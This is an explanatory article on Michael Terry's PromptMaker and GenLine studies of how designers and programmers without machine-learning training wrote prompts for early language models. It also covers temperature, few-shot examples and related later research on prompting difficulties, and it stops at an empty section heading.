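# Michael Terry on How Non-Experts Write Prompts: The PromptMaker and GenLine Studies

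## How prompting worked in 2021 and who counted as a non-expert

In 2022, Google researchers published two studies of people who instructed a large language model in ordinary language. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it is given. A prompt is the text a person gives the model to make it do something. In *PromptMaker*, Jiang, Olson and colleagues (2022) followed designers and other professionals who prototyped AI features by writing prompts. *Discovering the Syntax and Strategies of Natural Language Programming* (2022) is about programmers who used a tool named GenLine to request code in plain English. Both papers appeared at CHI, a large academic conference on human-computer interaction.

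Michael Terry is an author of both the PromptMaker and GenLine studies. Terry was an associate professor at the University of Waterloo, with courses listed from spring 2006 to winter 2015, and co-founded a human-computer interaction lab there with Ed Lank. Terry then became a research scientist at Google and a co-lead of its People and AI Research group (PAIR), which Google launched in 2017 to make AI easier to understand and use. Dixon and Terry (2023) signed *Responsible AI at Google Research* as the group's co-leads in May 2023, and VL/HCC's *Michael Terry*, a conference profile from 2024, still lists Terry as a co-lead. Whether Terry holds the post in late 2026 is less clear, because the Google Research profile gives no job title. In 2025, Terry co-authored a position paper on alignment between people and AI, which appears in ML Anthology's *Terry, Michael*. Terry's MIT talk, *Interactive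 Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI*, also discusses alignment, and uses "specification alignment" to mean a user and an AI reaching agreement on what the AI should produce.

Both papers were team efforts, but only the PromptMaker paper lists who did what. It credits Terry with proposing the initial study design, running user studies, giving scientific advice and helping to write the paper. Ellen Jiang and Edwin Toh led the engineering of the tool, Kristen Olson ran and managed user studies, and Carrie Cai guided the research and wrote much of the text. Terry is listed last on the GenLine paper, a position that often goes to a senior researcher in this field but does not show what each person contributed.

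### How a prompt turns continuation into a task

A language model extends a text one token at a time. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Jiang and colleagues use the opening "I went to the", which a model might continue with something about a store and apples. This procedure has no separate place for a request or a question, so users have to enter either one as text for the model to continue.

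So the person writing the prompt has to arrange the text in such a way that the answer they want is also the likeliest thing to come next. Jiang and colleagues describe two common ways to do it, with translation from English to French as the toy case. A zero-shot prompt states or sets up the task without giving examples. A few-shot prompt shows the task through a few pairs of inputs and outputs, then stops where the next output should go. ("Shot" is machine-learning jargon for an example of the task.)

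| | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model | The translation of "hello" into French is: | English: welcome French: bienvenue English: hello French: |
| What points to the task | The wording of an unfinished sentence | The labels and a worked example |
| Continuation the writer wants | bonjour | bonjour |

The zero-shot prompt in the table is a sentence with its last word missing, not a command, and a French word is the natural way to finish it. The few-shot prompt is a pattern that "bonjour" fits, and it contains no sentence.

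Examples help because an opening that looks clear to a person can belong to several kinds of document. Calvin University's *376 Unit 4*, a course unit on text generation, uses the opening "The capital of France is", which a model may continue as if it were writing a travel article or a multiple-choice question. Putting a few examples of the desired kind of answer before the opening makes a short factual answer more likely.

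Examples in a prompt do not change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so they don't help anyone who uses the model without them. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on examples. It takes an engineer, whereas anyone who can type can write a prompt. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors included Jiang, Cai and Terry, tested both methods on short Python programming problems. With a well-designed few-shot prompt, the largest model solved 59.6% of the problems. Fine-tuning on 374 further problems added about ten percentage points for most model sizes, so prompting alone accounted for most of the success in that test.

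### Temperature, and why the same prompt gives different answers

The model supplies probabilities, but something still has to choose a token, and this is where chance comes in. The usual method is a weighted draw. A setting called temperature controls how heavily the draw favours the likeliest tokens:

P(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the model's raw score for token i, and T is the temperature. The sum in the denominator runs over every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one.

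Suppose that at a temperature of 1, three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, so the most likely word is chosen more often. At a temperature of 2, they become roughly 47%, 33% and 19%, so the least likely word is chosen more often than before. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely word every time.

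Each token the model samples becomes part of the text it continues, so one unusual word early on can change everything that follows. Two runs of the same prompt may therefore begin alike and end up as different answers.

The programming experiment shows how much this can matter. Austin and colleagues drew 80 programs for each problem at a temperature of 0.5 and ran every one against a set of tests. For many of the problems that the model solved, only one or two of the 80 programs passed. A person who ran the same prompt once on one of these problems would have about a 98% or 99% chance of getting a program that fails. They might well decide from that one run, which is poor evidence, that the model cannot do the task or that the prompt is bad.

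Setting the temperature to zero makes outputs vary less but may not make them identical. Austin and colleagues used zero in a different test, where they wanted a single most likely output. But *DirectGPT* (2023), a paper on another way of interacting with language models, says in a footnote that some variation is to be expected for identical prompts even at low temperatures. People may also want variety, for example when inventing characters for a game, and a low setting reduces it. PromptMaker had a temperature slider and let the user choose.

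### The model behind the tools

PromptMaker ran on a model with 137 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues do not name it in their text, but they describe it as a version of an earlier Google chatbot model and cite the company's 2021 announcement of LaMDA, its conversational language model. *PromptChainer* (2022), on a tool for linking several prompts together, identifies the model in its experiments as LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters. It describes the model as roughly equivalent in size and capability to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that had made prompting widely known among developers.

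*LaMDA* (2022) reports that the training text contained 1.56 trillion words of public dialog and other public web documents. The model in the programming experiment also had 137 billion parameters at its largest. Odena and colleagues call it LaMDA PT in the abstract that Google posted for that paper. It was a general model that had learned some programming in training. Its training data included web pages that mix code with explanation, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, but no source code files as such. Austin and colleagues counted 18.7 billion tokens in those pages, about 0.7% of the 2.81 trillion total.

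It is less clear whether GenLine ran on the same model. The abstract of *Discovering the Syntax and Strategies of Natural Language Programming* mentions only "a large generative language model" and a set of task-specific prompts. The pseudonymous writer Gwern includes GenLine in a *‘LaMDA’ directory* of research done with the model, but explains in the accompanying *Directory Listing* that the collection is based on inference, partly from the model sizes that papers report, because Google's researchers were not allowed to name LaMDA. GenLine's inclusion is therefore still a guess, but a good one, since the same people were working at the same company at about the same time.

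These models had mostly not been trained to follow instructions, which matters for understanding both studies. Developers now usually train a language model a second time, on requests paired with good responses and on people's judgements of its answers, so that it tends to attempt what a plain instruction asks. Models trained to follow instructions existed by 2021 but were not yet in common use. A model without this second training may well continue "Translate hello into French" with another exercise, since textbooks are full of lists of exercises. Readers who have only used recent chatbots can easily miss this and mistake the care people put into phrasing in 2021 for fussiness.

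### What a prototype needed before prompts

Designers make prototypes, rough early versions of a product, to test an idea before putting much work into it. Machine learning features had been hard to prototype. Jiang and colleagues mention, for example, a tool that rewrites a peer review to make it more polite. The conventional way to build it would be to collect many pairs of harsh and polite reviews, write code to train a model on them, train it, check the results, and set up a server so that people could try it. A team would need data, programming and people who know how to train models before it could find out whether the idea was any good.

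The amount of data required could be prohibitive on its own. Dixon and Terry, writing in 2023 about software that detects toxic comments, describe the older goal of collecting millions of examples over months or years to build a single classifier for all uses. They contrast this with newer methods, built on large language models, that could produce a good classifier from as few as 80 examples.

Designers without a working model simulated one by drawing static screens or writing out by hand the conversations they hoped a chatbot would have. Some ran "Wizard of Oz" sessions, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. These methods are fine for testing a layout but much worse at revealing what a real model would get wrong, because the designer or the hidden person invents its answers. Moving beyond these methods took much more work. One participant told Jiang and colleagues that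 once a project needs code, "someone has to write a backend and server, everyone needs a Linux box".

Machine-learning engineers were scarce too. Some designers had none on their team, and those who found one had to persuade that person to spend time on an unproven idea. Designers needed an expert even to find out what a model could do. Prompting changed this because a general model was already running on a server. A designer could supply a few examples, or only a sentence, and look at real output.

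### Three kinds of non-expert

In this setting, a non-expert is a person without training in machine learning. Non-experts differ in what they can check for themselves.

The PromptMaker study focused on professionals without machine-learning training. Six designers, a content strategist and a program manager took part in a three-week sprint in August 2021. They came from teams working on products such as games and conversational agents, and were used to turning a vague idea into something other people could try, which is much of what writing a prompt requires. They also had an introduction to language models and an online tutorial on prompting. Jiang and colleagues also drew on a March 2021 workshop with three front-end engineers, who build the parts of a website that users see. These three fit the label "non-expert" less well because they wrote software for a living and had been building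 features with prompts for several months.

GenLine was meant for programmers new to language models. They had no special knowledge of how such a model works, but they could read the code it produced and spot mistakes. Although a designer can judge whether a travel recommendation sounds right, a person who cannot program can judge forty lines of JavaScript only by running them. This group has also changed quickly. For the 2023 study in *DirectGPT*, the researchers admitted only people with experience of both programming and ChatGPT, and they found all twelve participants within a single institution.

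Neither Google study covers the general public. *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language* (2025) is about this wider group, which it calls "end users", people who may never have programmed. The PromptMaker participants all worked at Google, so they had colleagues to ask and a professional reason to keep going when their first prompts failed. Somebody at home with a spreadsheet problem may have neither. Jiang and colleagues did not claim to cover the general public, but they hoped that later work would lower the barriers for it. Hardly any members of the public were writing prompts in 2021. Turner Lee, Yaraghi and colleagues (2023), in *Around the halls*, date public awareness of generative AI to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, about six months after Google's researchers presented both papers at the CHI conference.

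## PromptMaker: designers build prototypes by writing prompts

Prompt-based prototyping means building a rough working version of an AI feature by writing a prompt instead of training a model. Jiang and colleagues named the practice and built a tool for it, PromptMaker. A prompt for a prototype is harder to write than a question for a chatbot because it has to work for inputs its author hasn't seen. For example, a designer wants a translation prompt to work for any word a user might enter, not just "hello".

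### How the tool worked

The PromptMaker screen had one panel for writing the prompt and another for testing it. In the writing panel, users chose between two modes. Freeform mode was an ordinary text box, where users put a name in double square brackets, such as word, to mark the part of the prompt that would change. They then typed a test input, such as "hello", in the other panel and pressed "Run". The software replaced the bracketed name with "hello" and sent the finished text to the model.

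Structured mode was for few-shot prompts and worked like a small table. Each row held one example, so a row for translation might contain "welcome" and "bienvenue". The software joined the rows into a single piece of text before sending it, so users didn't have to do this by hand.

In both modes, PromptMaker showed several of the model's outputs at once. Users could read them, change the prompt's wording, add test inputs, move the temperature slider and run the prompt again. They could also share a prompt with colleagues through a gallery, or export it in a form that a web application could call.

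In 2023, Google launched MakerSuite, a public tool similar to PromptMaker. Dixon and Terry write that MakerSuite builds on the PromptMaker research. Çakmakli (2024), in *Responsible AI at Google Research: User Experience Team*, describes Google AI Studio as an evolution of MakerSuite.

### The sprint and the workshop

The eight professionals in the August 2021 sprint spent the first week learning what language models are and thinking up ideas, then received PromptMaker in the second week. The organisers encouraged them to try several ideas and settle on one or two per team by the start of week three. Researchers interviewed them at the start of week two and again at the end of week three, asking how they had prototyped before, how they were using the tool and what it had changed.

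The one-hour workshop in March 2021 involved three front-end engineers who had been using prompts to build features for a web tool for creative writers. The researchers asked them what was good and bad about working this way and had them sketch improvements. The workshop came five months before the sprint, and the paper describes only the sprint participants as receiving PromptMaker, so it is safest to read the engineers' remarks as about prompting in general.

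The sprint ended with eight prototypes, including ones for writing reading-comprehension questions about a paragraph, inventing characters and roles for a game, choosing a chess move, recommending things to do in a given place, and answering questions about the weather in a character's voice. "Prototype" here means something that ran, whether or not it worked well, and the paper does not report how often any of them gave a good answer. Another prototype classified the scientific method used in a paragraph, yet one participant's attempt at a "scientific method classifier" did not work reliably.

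The outputs sometimes impressed participants and sometimes baffled them. One participant gave the model some podcast introductions of celebrities, in the style of *This American Life*, and got a convincing introduction of Michelle Obama, who was not among the examples. Another asked a chatbot prototype whether it had a social media account and found that "it will just make something up". Some participants blamed themselves for bad results and thought someone else could write a better prompt.

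### What participants said they gained

Participants most valued being able to try an idea without first finding a programmer or machine-learning engineer. One sketched an idea in 20 minutes and did not have to write a long document or slide deck to explain it. Another estimated the gain in speed as "Maybe four times as fast!", but the researchers did not time anybody. In their post on MakerSuite, Dixon and Terry say it shortens prototyping "from months to minutes". That would be thousands of times faster, so the two figures can hardly describe the same thing. One may be about sketching an idea and the other about training a model, but neither source gives the basis for its figure.

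Participants also got a sense of what was feasible. The man who tried the scientific method classifier found it too hard for the model. He then made a generator of word definitions, which seemed too easy, and a generator of game characters, which was about right. He could not have learned this by writing sample dialogues himself.

Jiang and colleagues add two warnings about this kind of learning. An idea may still be workable after a prompt fails, because a better prompt or a specially trained model might succeed. And a prompt that works on a few inputs may fail in real use, where people will enter things the designer never tried. They suggest telling new users about both limits at the outset. The warnings matter because the attraction of prompting was its speed, and a 20-minute test can lead a designer to wrongly drop an idea.

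A working prompt also gave colleagues something to discuss. A designer and an engineer could try the same prototype, so the designer had less to explain in the abstract. One participant felt more comfortable asking for an engineer's time after showing that the idea was at least plausible. Prompts were also easy to borrow. One participant wrote a prompt about Seattle with the labels "Place:" and "Description:", and colleagues kept the format but rewrote the text in the voices of Tony Soprano and a "Hipster guy".

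These reports come from eleven employees of one company, and the people questioning them belonged to the team that had built the tool. No comparison group worked on the same ideas without it. *Prompt-based Prototyping with Large Language Models* appeared in the CHI conference's case study track, according to Google's page for the paper. A case study is a reasonable way to find out what happens when people first use a tool, but a poor way to measure how much time it saves them. Designers who had no engineer available plausibly got further with prompts, but the size of the gain is unknown.

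A later study, *PromptInfuser* (Petridis, Terry and Cai, 2023), did include a comparison. It tested a plugin for the design program Figma that connects prompts to visual mock-ups, which some sprint participants had wanted to do. Fourteen professional designers worked both with the plugin and in the usual way, with the mock-up in Figma and the prompt in a separate editor. They rated the plugin as more efficient and better at revealing problems with the interface, though some found it more tiring to think about the prompt and the screen together. But both ways of working relied on prompts, so the study cannot show how much more efficient prompting is than older methods.

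Designers can now ask for much more than a single text feature. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 designers, engineers, managers and others who describe a product in ordinary language and have an AI write the code for a working prototype. They too reported faster iteration and lower barriers to taking part, along with unreliable code and trouble debugging it. This agreement shows that the experience is not limited to Google in 2021, but the later study also relied on interviews, so it does not supply the missing measurement.

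### Turning a goal into a prompt

One participant wanted a prompt that would take a vocabulary word and produce an example sentence. "The sentence that uses the word word would be:" worked well, but "Use the word word in a sentence:" did not, although most people would find it the plainer request.

Jiang and colleagues think some prompts probably work better because they more closely match patterns in the model's training text. The wording that worked is an unfinished statement, while the other is an instruction, which a model of that period might well have continued with another exercise. This explanation fits how such models work, but the researchers did not test it.

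Beginners had assumed that the model would understand a request as a colleague would. To get good results, they had to work out what text on the internet tends to come just before the kind of text they wanted. They found this counter-intuitive and relied on tips from one another, for example that adding "tldr:" (short for "too long; didn't read") tends to produce a summary. Some moved to few-shot prompts because having to decide what the input was, what the output was, and what a good pair looked like gave them a more orderly way to work.

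Two years later, people outside the sprint had similar trouble. In *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications*, Subramonyam, Dieber and colleagues (2024) watched 39 professionals in the United States and India use MakerSuite to design a tool that writes marketing copy. Each team had a designer, an engineer and a product manager. Most teams started with an advertisement they liked and tried to find a prompt that would produce something similar by trial and error. They also found the results sensitive to particular phrases. An outside firm recruited the participants, so the study is a useful check on the first, although two of its four authors worked at Google.

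### Finding examples

Few-shot prompts need examples, and Jiang and colleagues call the work of getting them "example-sourcing". Most participants made up their examples on the spot. A few searched the web or their own files. One of them had a collection of *Star Trek* scripts but had to remove stray line breaks and other clutter first. Prompting greatly reduced the traditional machine-learning work of collecting and cleaning data, but did not eliminate it.

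People who invented examples soon ran short of ideas. One participant brought in a creative writer, whose own voice showed in the material. Another got more examples from the model: he ran the prompt, scrolled through the outputs until he found a good one, added it to the prompt and ran it again. This worked, but it took a lot of scrolling. The method can also produce examples that are too similar. A product manager in Subramonyam and colleagues' study noticed that the examples she generated from a single advertisement all came out very much like it.

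### Debugging a prompt that keeps returning to Seattle

One participant wanted descriptions of various cities for tourists. Some of the examples in the prompt described Seattle, and the model kept producing descriptions related to Seattle whatever the participant tried. Jiang and colleagues call this under-generalising, meaning the output stays too close to the examples. Participants also had the opposite problem, where the output strayed too far from the examples.

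The Seattle case shows a weakness of teaching by example. The participant wanted the model to copy the descriptions' style but change the subject. A description of Seattle is an example of both, and nothing in it indicates which to keep. Participants facing this kind of problem deleted examples that seemed too influential, added others on different subjects, or reordered the examples so that a different one came last.

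There was evidence that reordering examples could affect a model's output. *Calibrate Before Use*, a 2021 paper on few-shot prompts for GPT-3, gave a small version of the model four examples of text labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. The model favoured whichever label was more common among the examples, and also the label that came last. In another of the paper's tests, adding one example to a prompt that had none lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. These tests used labelling tasks and a different model, so they make the participants' theory about the final example plausible but do not prove it for travel writing.

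People can also get stuck on an example. Subramonyam and colleagues illustrated the task in their first five sessions with a detailed example of a beauty product, and the teams tended to design a tool for that product instead of a general one. Teams did better after the researchers added examples from other brands.

Even with varied examples, participants struggled to find the cause of a bad result. Many parts of a prompt might matter, including its keywords, phrasing, labels and length. One participant who asked for a certain number of sentences could not tell whether the model was responding to that request or to the length of the example summary. Others wanted the model to follow firm rules, such as writing only one sentence or using the usual steps for booking a restaurant table, but found no reliable way to express them. Outputs also varied from run to run, so a different result was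 not necessarily caused by a change in the prompt. One participant wondered whether Google had upgraded something in the meantime.

### Judging whether a prompt has improved

A small calculation shows how misleading this variation can be. Suppose that prompt A gives an acceptable answer 60% of the time and prompt B 80% of the time, and that each run is independent of the others. A designer has just changed A into B, which is a real improvement, and runs each prompt once:

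- B succeeds and A fails in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases.
- Both succeed or both fail in (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 56% of cases.
- A succeeds and B fails in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of cases.

The designer will see the improvement less than a third of the time. About one time in eight, the better prompt will look worse, and the designer may well undo a good change. Even two runs of prompt A will disagree in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and the designer could easily mistake that difference for the effect of an edit or an upgrade.

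More runs help, but somebody has to read the results:

| Runs of each prompt | Outputs to read | B ahead | Tie | A ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| 10 | 20 | 78% | 12% | 11% |
| 50 | 100 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

The percentages are rounded, so a row may not add up to 100. At ten runs each, the worse prompt comes out ahead about one time in ten. At fifty runs each, the comparison is reliable, but the designer has to judge a hundred texts, and then another fifty after the next edit. The more experienced participants complained about this. "It's a pain to read all of these things," one said. Another admitted to just eyeballing the results.

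Many participants ran a prompt several times to see whether a behaviour was consistent. Some tested it on extreme cases, or on subjects they knew well enough to spot a mistake. Others began at a low temperature to check that the output was sensible, then raised it to see whether the results became interesting or irrelevant. These are sound habits, but testing a prompt on only a few familiar inputs can still be misleading.

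In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models 198 difficult science questions and asked each question 100 times with each wording of the prompt. Answers to the same question varied between runs even at a temperature of zero. Among other wordings, they compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". For GPT-4o, the larger model, the success rates of these two wordings differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, but the difference across all the questions was negligible. A designer who tested on only one of those two questions could run it 100 times and still be confidently wrong about which wording is better in general.

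The remedy is to test both prompts on the same varied inputs, as the experienced prompt writers in the PromptMaker study had asked to do. They wanted standard test sets and a quality score, preferably automatic, that they could track across versions. But the scores they proposed, such as the number of pronouns, suited only their own projects.

Tools now meet part of the request. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 72 tools for developing prompts, including PromptMaker, and updated their sample in October 2026. Many of the tools can now store test inputs, calculate scores or show the outputs of two versions side by side. None shows which part of an edit caused a particular behaviour, or how representative the test inputs are. In a survey of professional developers, about nine in ten of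 those who rated these two needs said help with them would be very or extremely useful. Liang and colleagues also watched eight developers revise their own prompts, and one described comparing two versions as "a lot of manual comparison and eyeballing".

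## GenLine: asking for code in plain English

GenLine worked inside a code editor. Users typed one request at a time, and the Google researchers had written the rest of the prompt in advance, whereas PromptMaker users wrote the whole prompt themselves. Someone building a web page could type "Make an OK button" and get back the code for the button and a preview.

### A request inside a ready-made prompt

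GenLine placed each request inside a prompt for one kind of task, so that the model was less likely to continue "Make an OK button" with a second instruction instead of code. Users chose the prompt with the label "html:" for HTML, which defines what is on a web page, or "css:" for CSS, which controls how the page looks. A ready-made HTML prompt might be a few-shot prompt with several descriptions of page elements, each followed by its code, and then the user's request.

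This made the user's job much smaller than with PromptMaker. A GenLine request only had to work once, and the user could read the code and throw it away. But when a request failed, the user could change little besides the wording and the label.

Users could also mix code with English. A programmer might type "when #ok is clicked, hide the menu", where "#ok" is the code's existing name for a particular button. Using the name is shorter than describing the button and identifies it unambiguously.

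### Fourteen people, two tasks and a week

Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022) summarise the GenLine study in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* Fourteen participants had a week to complete two website-building tasks with the tool. They recorded their screens as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

Participants liked using GenLine to look up commands they did not remember and to write boilerplate, routine code that takes little thought. The abstract of *Discovering the Syntax and Strategies of Natural Language Programming* describes the experience as sometimes "magical" and reports that requests varied widely in scope and specificity. Some described a high-level goal, but most asked for roughly one line of code, about what "Make an OK button" would need.

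Novice programmers wrote mainly in English, while experts were more likely to include code. Experts may simply have had more code to include, or they may have noticed that code worked better. The difference between the groups is consistent with both explanations.

When the model returned the wrong thing, people asked for less or replaced some of their words. The researchers did not see any one strategy work better than the rest, but fourteen people working on open-ended tasks are too few to reveal a modest difference, especially if the output varied from run to run as it did in PromptMaker.

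### Whether plain English had a "syntax"

Participants felt that they had to learn the model's "syntax", even though they were typing English. In a programming language, syntax is a published set of rules for arranging symbols, which anyone can look up. If a programmer leaves out a bracket, the code won't run, and the software usually reports where the problem is. Adding the bracket fixes that error permanently.

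GenLine had no list of permitted sentences, so the word "syntax" is wrong if taken literally. A language model will return something for almost any request, so a badly worded request leads to bad code instead of an error message, and the user has to guess what went wrong.

Participants were right, though, that some kinds of English worked better than others. Designers using PromptMaker had found the same. Sarkar and colleagues also describe a study of 20 programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type. The programmers often wrote a comment to get the code they wanted, then tidied up the comment after accepting the code. They evidently thought the wording that had worked for the model was not good enough for a human reader.

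In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) saw something similar among people asking for calculations in a spreadsheet. Adding code-like notation, such as quotation marks and parentheses, tended to improve the results. One participant typed "rows where basement not zero" to find houses with a basement, and remarked that it would not make sense to say this aloud. Liu and colleagues suggest that different systems may develop subtly different "dialects". "Dialect" is a better word than "syntax" because people pick up a dialect by listening to how others use it, and mistakes in it don't produce error messages.

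### One request at three levels of detail

Users find it difficult to decide how much detail to put in a request, as well as how to word it. Sarkar and colleagues use the term "fuzzy abstraction matching" for the problem of finding the level of detail at which a model will carry out a request correctly. They consider it the same problem that GenLine's researchers called an "uncanny valley", a phrase usually applied to robots that look almost human.

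One of the spreadsheet tasks in Liu and colleagues' study makes a good example. The sheet lists astronauts, with one column for their total hours in space and another for their missions, separated by commas. The user wants each astronaut's average mission length. Here is the request at three levels of detail:

| Level | Request | What the model still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Calculate average mission length | Which columns to use, what to divide, how to count missions |
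| Method | Divide each astronaut's hours in space by their number of missions | How to count missions |
| Close to code | Divide "Space Flight (hr)" by the number of commas in "Missions" plus 1 | Very little |

In Liu and colleagues' example, the first request produced code that counted how often "STS", the label for space shuttle flights, appeared in the missions column. Astronauts who had never flown on the shuttle were therefore counted as having no missions, and their cells came out empty, which at least made the error visible. The error in Joseph Acaba's cell would have been harder to notice. Acaba had spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, but only one was labelled STS, so the code would give an average of 3,307 hours per mission instead of 1,653.5.

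When a participant in the study asked for the average in similarly general terms, the model failed in a different way. It produced a list of 23 numbers, starting with the correct 1,653.5, instead of writing a calculation, as if it had already worked out the answers. The participant then asked for the total hours divided by the number of missions, and the model wrote a formula.

But more detail is not always better. Somebody who can write the third request has already solved the problem and could probably write the spreadsheet formula too. Sarkar and colleagues quote a programmer's complaint that such comments are "just another very inefficient programming language". The user wants to write the vaguest request that still works, but how vague it can be depends on the task and the model, and nothing on the screen shows this.

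The problem is "fuzzy" because language models accept requests at every level. Older systems that took commands in English often failed on sentences they were not built for, which annoyed users but showed them the system's limits. A language model fills in whatever the user has left out, sometimes correctly, so users can get started more easily but have more trouble learning its limits.

### Translating the code back into English

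To deal with this problem, Liu and colleagues built an add-in for Microsoft Excel that used Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code. The user typed a request, Codex wrote a short Python program, and the add-in ran the program and put the result in the spreadsheet. Users saw a numbered list of steps in English that described what the program did, but never the program itself. They could edit any step and run the list as a new request.

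Software with fixed rules, not the language model, produced these steps from the code, so they described what the program did in words that Codex was likely to turn back into the same program. The researchers changed some of the vocabulary for people who do not program, for example by writing "text" instead of "string". When they fed the steps back into Codex, the output was the same about 85% of the time.

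One of the tasks shows how useful the steps could be. Participants had to find out how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. For one participant, the program counted the games played in New Orleans. The result was believable, and someone who saw only the number might have accepted it. But the first step on the list read "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", and the participant changed it to select rows where the New Orleans Saints were the winner.

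Half of the study's 24 participants used this tool. The other half used a version that replaced the steps with general advice to describe the task in stages, state what kind of result they expected, and not rely on background knowledge. Everyone completed all three tasks. The group that saw the steps took 32 minutes and 38 seconds on average, against 27 minutes and 51 seconds for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the third task, the group that saw the steps needed an average of 4.5 requests and the other group 2.4, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Questionnaires about effort and ease of use also showed no clear difference between the groups.

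The evidence that the steps helped therefore comes from what people said while working and in interviews. Liu and colleagues conclude that the steps gave users a better idea of what the tool could do, helped them recover from failures and made them feel more in control. This is plausible, and the comparison was demanding because the other group also had help. But each group had only twelve people, and the team was testing its own idea. Fourteen of the 24 participants described themselves as moderately or highly experienced programmers, so the results may not apply to people who cannot program at all.

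Liu and colleagues also found that people struggle to find the right level of detail, but their participants responded to failure differently. GenLine users often asked for less. Liu and colleagues' participants rarely did, and far more often named the columns to use or explained how to do the calculation. The tasks may explain the difference. A programmer can build a web page one line at a time, so asking for less is a sensible way to make progress, but a partly calculated average is not much use.

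### An experiment with 120 beginners

In both studies, people had to judge for themselves whether the code was right. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, removed that task to test whether describing a program is hard on its own. They recruited 120 students from three American institutions whose only programming course had been an introductory one.

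Each student tried to get Codex to solve eight of 48 problems based on material from such courses. The researchers showed example inputs and outputs instead of an English description, which students could have copied. In one problem, the list 2, 2, 2 and the number 3 gave 8, 8, 8, while the list 1, 2, 3 and the number 1 gave 1, 2, 3. The student had to work out that the program raises every number in the list to a given power, and then describe this in English. A website with a cartoon cow named Charlie sent the description to Codex, tested the code and showed the student which tests had failed. Half of the problems had a time limit, but students could otherwise rewrite the description as often as they liked. They could not edit the code.

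Only 24% of the attempts produced a working program. Students eventually solved 57% of their problems, or 4.7 out of eight on average. One student succeeded after 32 attempts, and another gave up after 26. To check whether students had been unlucky, the researchers ran the prompts repeatedly on a similar model, StarCoder, and estimated a 22% chance of success for a single run.

The experiment goes further than the GenLine study because it shows students failing to describe programs they could more or less have written themselves, even when software checks the code for them. It does not show how the general public would do, although people with no training would probably find it harder. Students whose only programming experience was the introductory course had a 17% chance of success per run, compared with 24% for those who had also programmed elsewhere.

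Learning from failure was especially hard for two reasons. Students sometimes submitted an unchanged description and got a different program. One of them asked, "If I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" Also, 72 of the 120 students changed a description at least once and got exactly the same wrong program back. Neither would happen if the students were learning an ordinary syntax.

Many students had a theory like that of the GenLine participants. When asked how Charlie worked, 46 said that it looked for keywords, and some of them pictured a dictionary that matched each keyword to a piece of code. Nguyen and colleagues think these students were right that sounding like a programmer helps, but wrong about why, because the model uses the whole description and does not look up words one by one. Students who compared Charlie to ChatGPT or Copilot had a slightly higher chance of success,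 27% against 22% for the others. They may have understood the model better, or they may just have had more practice with such tools.

When a description failed, 48 students mentioned adding detail and only four mentioned removing any. This fits the spreadsheet study better than the GenLine one. Sometimes the missing detail was an oversight, as when a student forgot to say that a word should be in capital letters. *Substance Beats Style* (2024), a paper on why beginning students fail to write code with language models, argues that a prompt's content matters more than its wording.

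Codex is long out of date. Current models would write correct code for these problems far more often, so the success rates in both studies no longer apply. But a better model would have no more information than Codex had about the capital letters people forgot to mention.

### What the GenLine researchers proposed

According to Sarkar and colleagues, the GenLine researchers suggested four ways to help users. A tool could reword requests automatically, suggest a simpler task, suggest how to break a task into parts, or give new users a better introduction and tutorials.

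Some commercial tools now reword prompts automatically. Bolt.new, a service that builds websites and apps from written descriptions, can "enhance" a user's prompt, according to a blog post by Crazy Egg, a web analytics company. A similar service, Base44, has ready-made styling instructions that users can add to their own, much like GenLine's labels. The post describes one user's experience with these tools and doesn't test whether rewording helps. Rewording can fix an awkward phrase and may add a sensible guess about what the user wants, but the student who forgot the capital letters would still have to notice the omission.

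Tools now do most of the work of breaking a task into parts. The product teams that Li and colleagues interviewed asked for whole prototypes, whereas most GenLine requests asked for about a line of code. Before changing any files, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can also draft a plan for the user to approve. Such a plan resembles the numbered steps in Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet tool, but that tool derived its steps from the finished code. An agent writes its plan first, so the code may not follow it.

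## Why prompting is hard: the model, the user's expectations or the unstated goal

Designers using PromptMaker and programmers using GenLine both had trouble getting what they wanted by asking for it in ordinary English. The three main explanations differ on how much of this trouble better models will remove.

| Explanation | Why a request fails | What should happen as models improve |
|---|---|---|
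| Wording | The model reacts to particular phrases, so two requests with the same meaning get different results | The difficulty should disappear |
| Expectations | The user treats the model like a person, and so instructs and checks it badly | The difficulty should shrink as models respond more like people, or as users learn |
| Missing information | The request leaves out something the user cares about | The difficulty should remain, except where the model can guess or ask |

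A single bad prompt can suffer from all three problems at once, so collecting failures does not show which explanation is right.

### Sensitivity to wording

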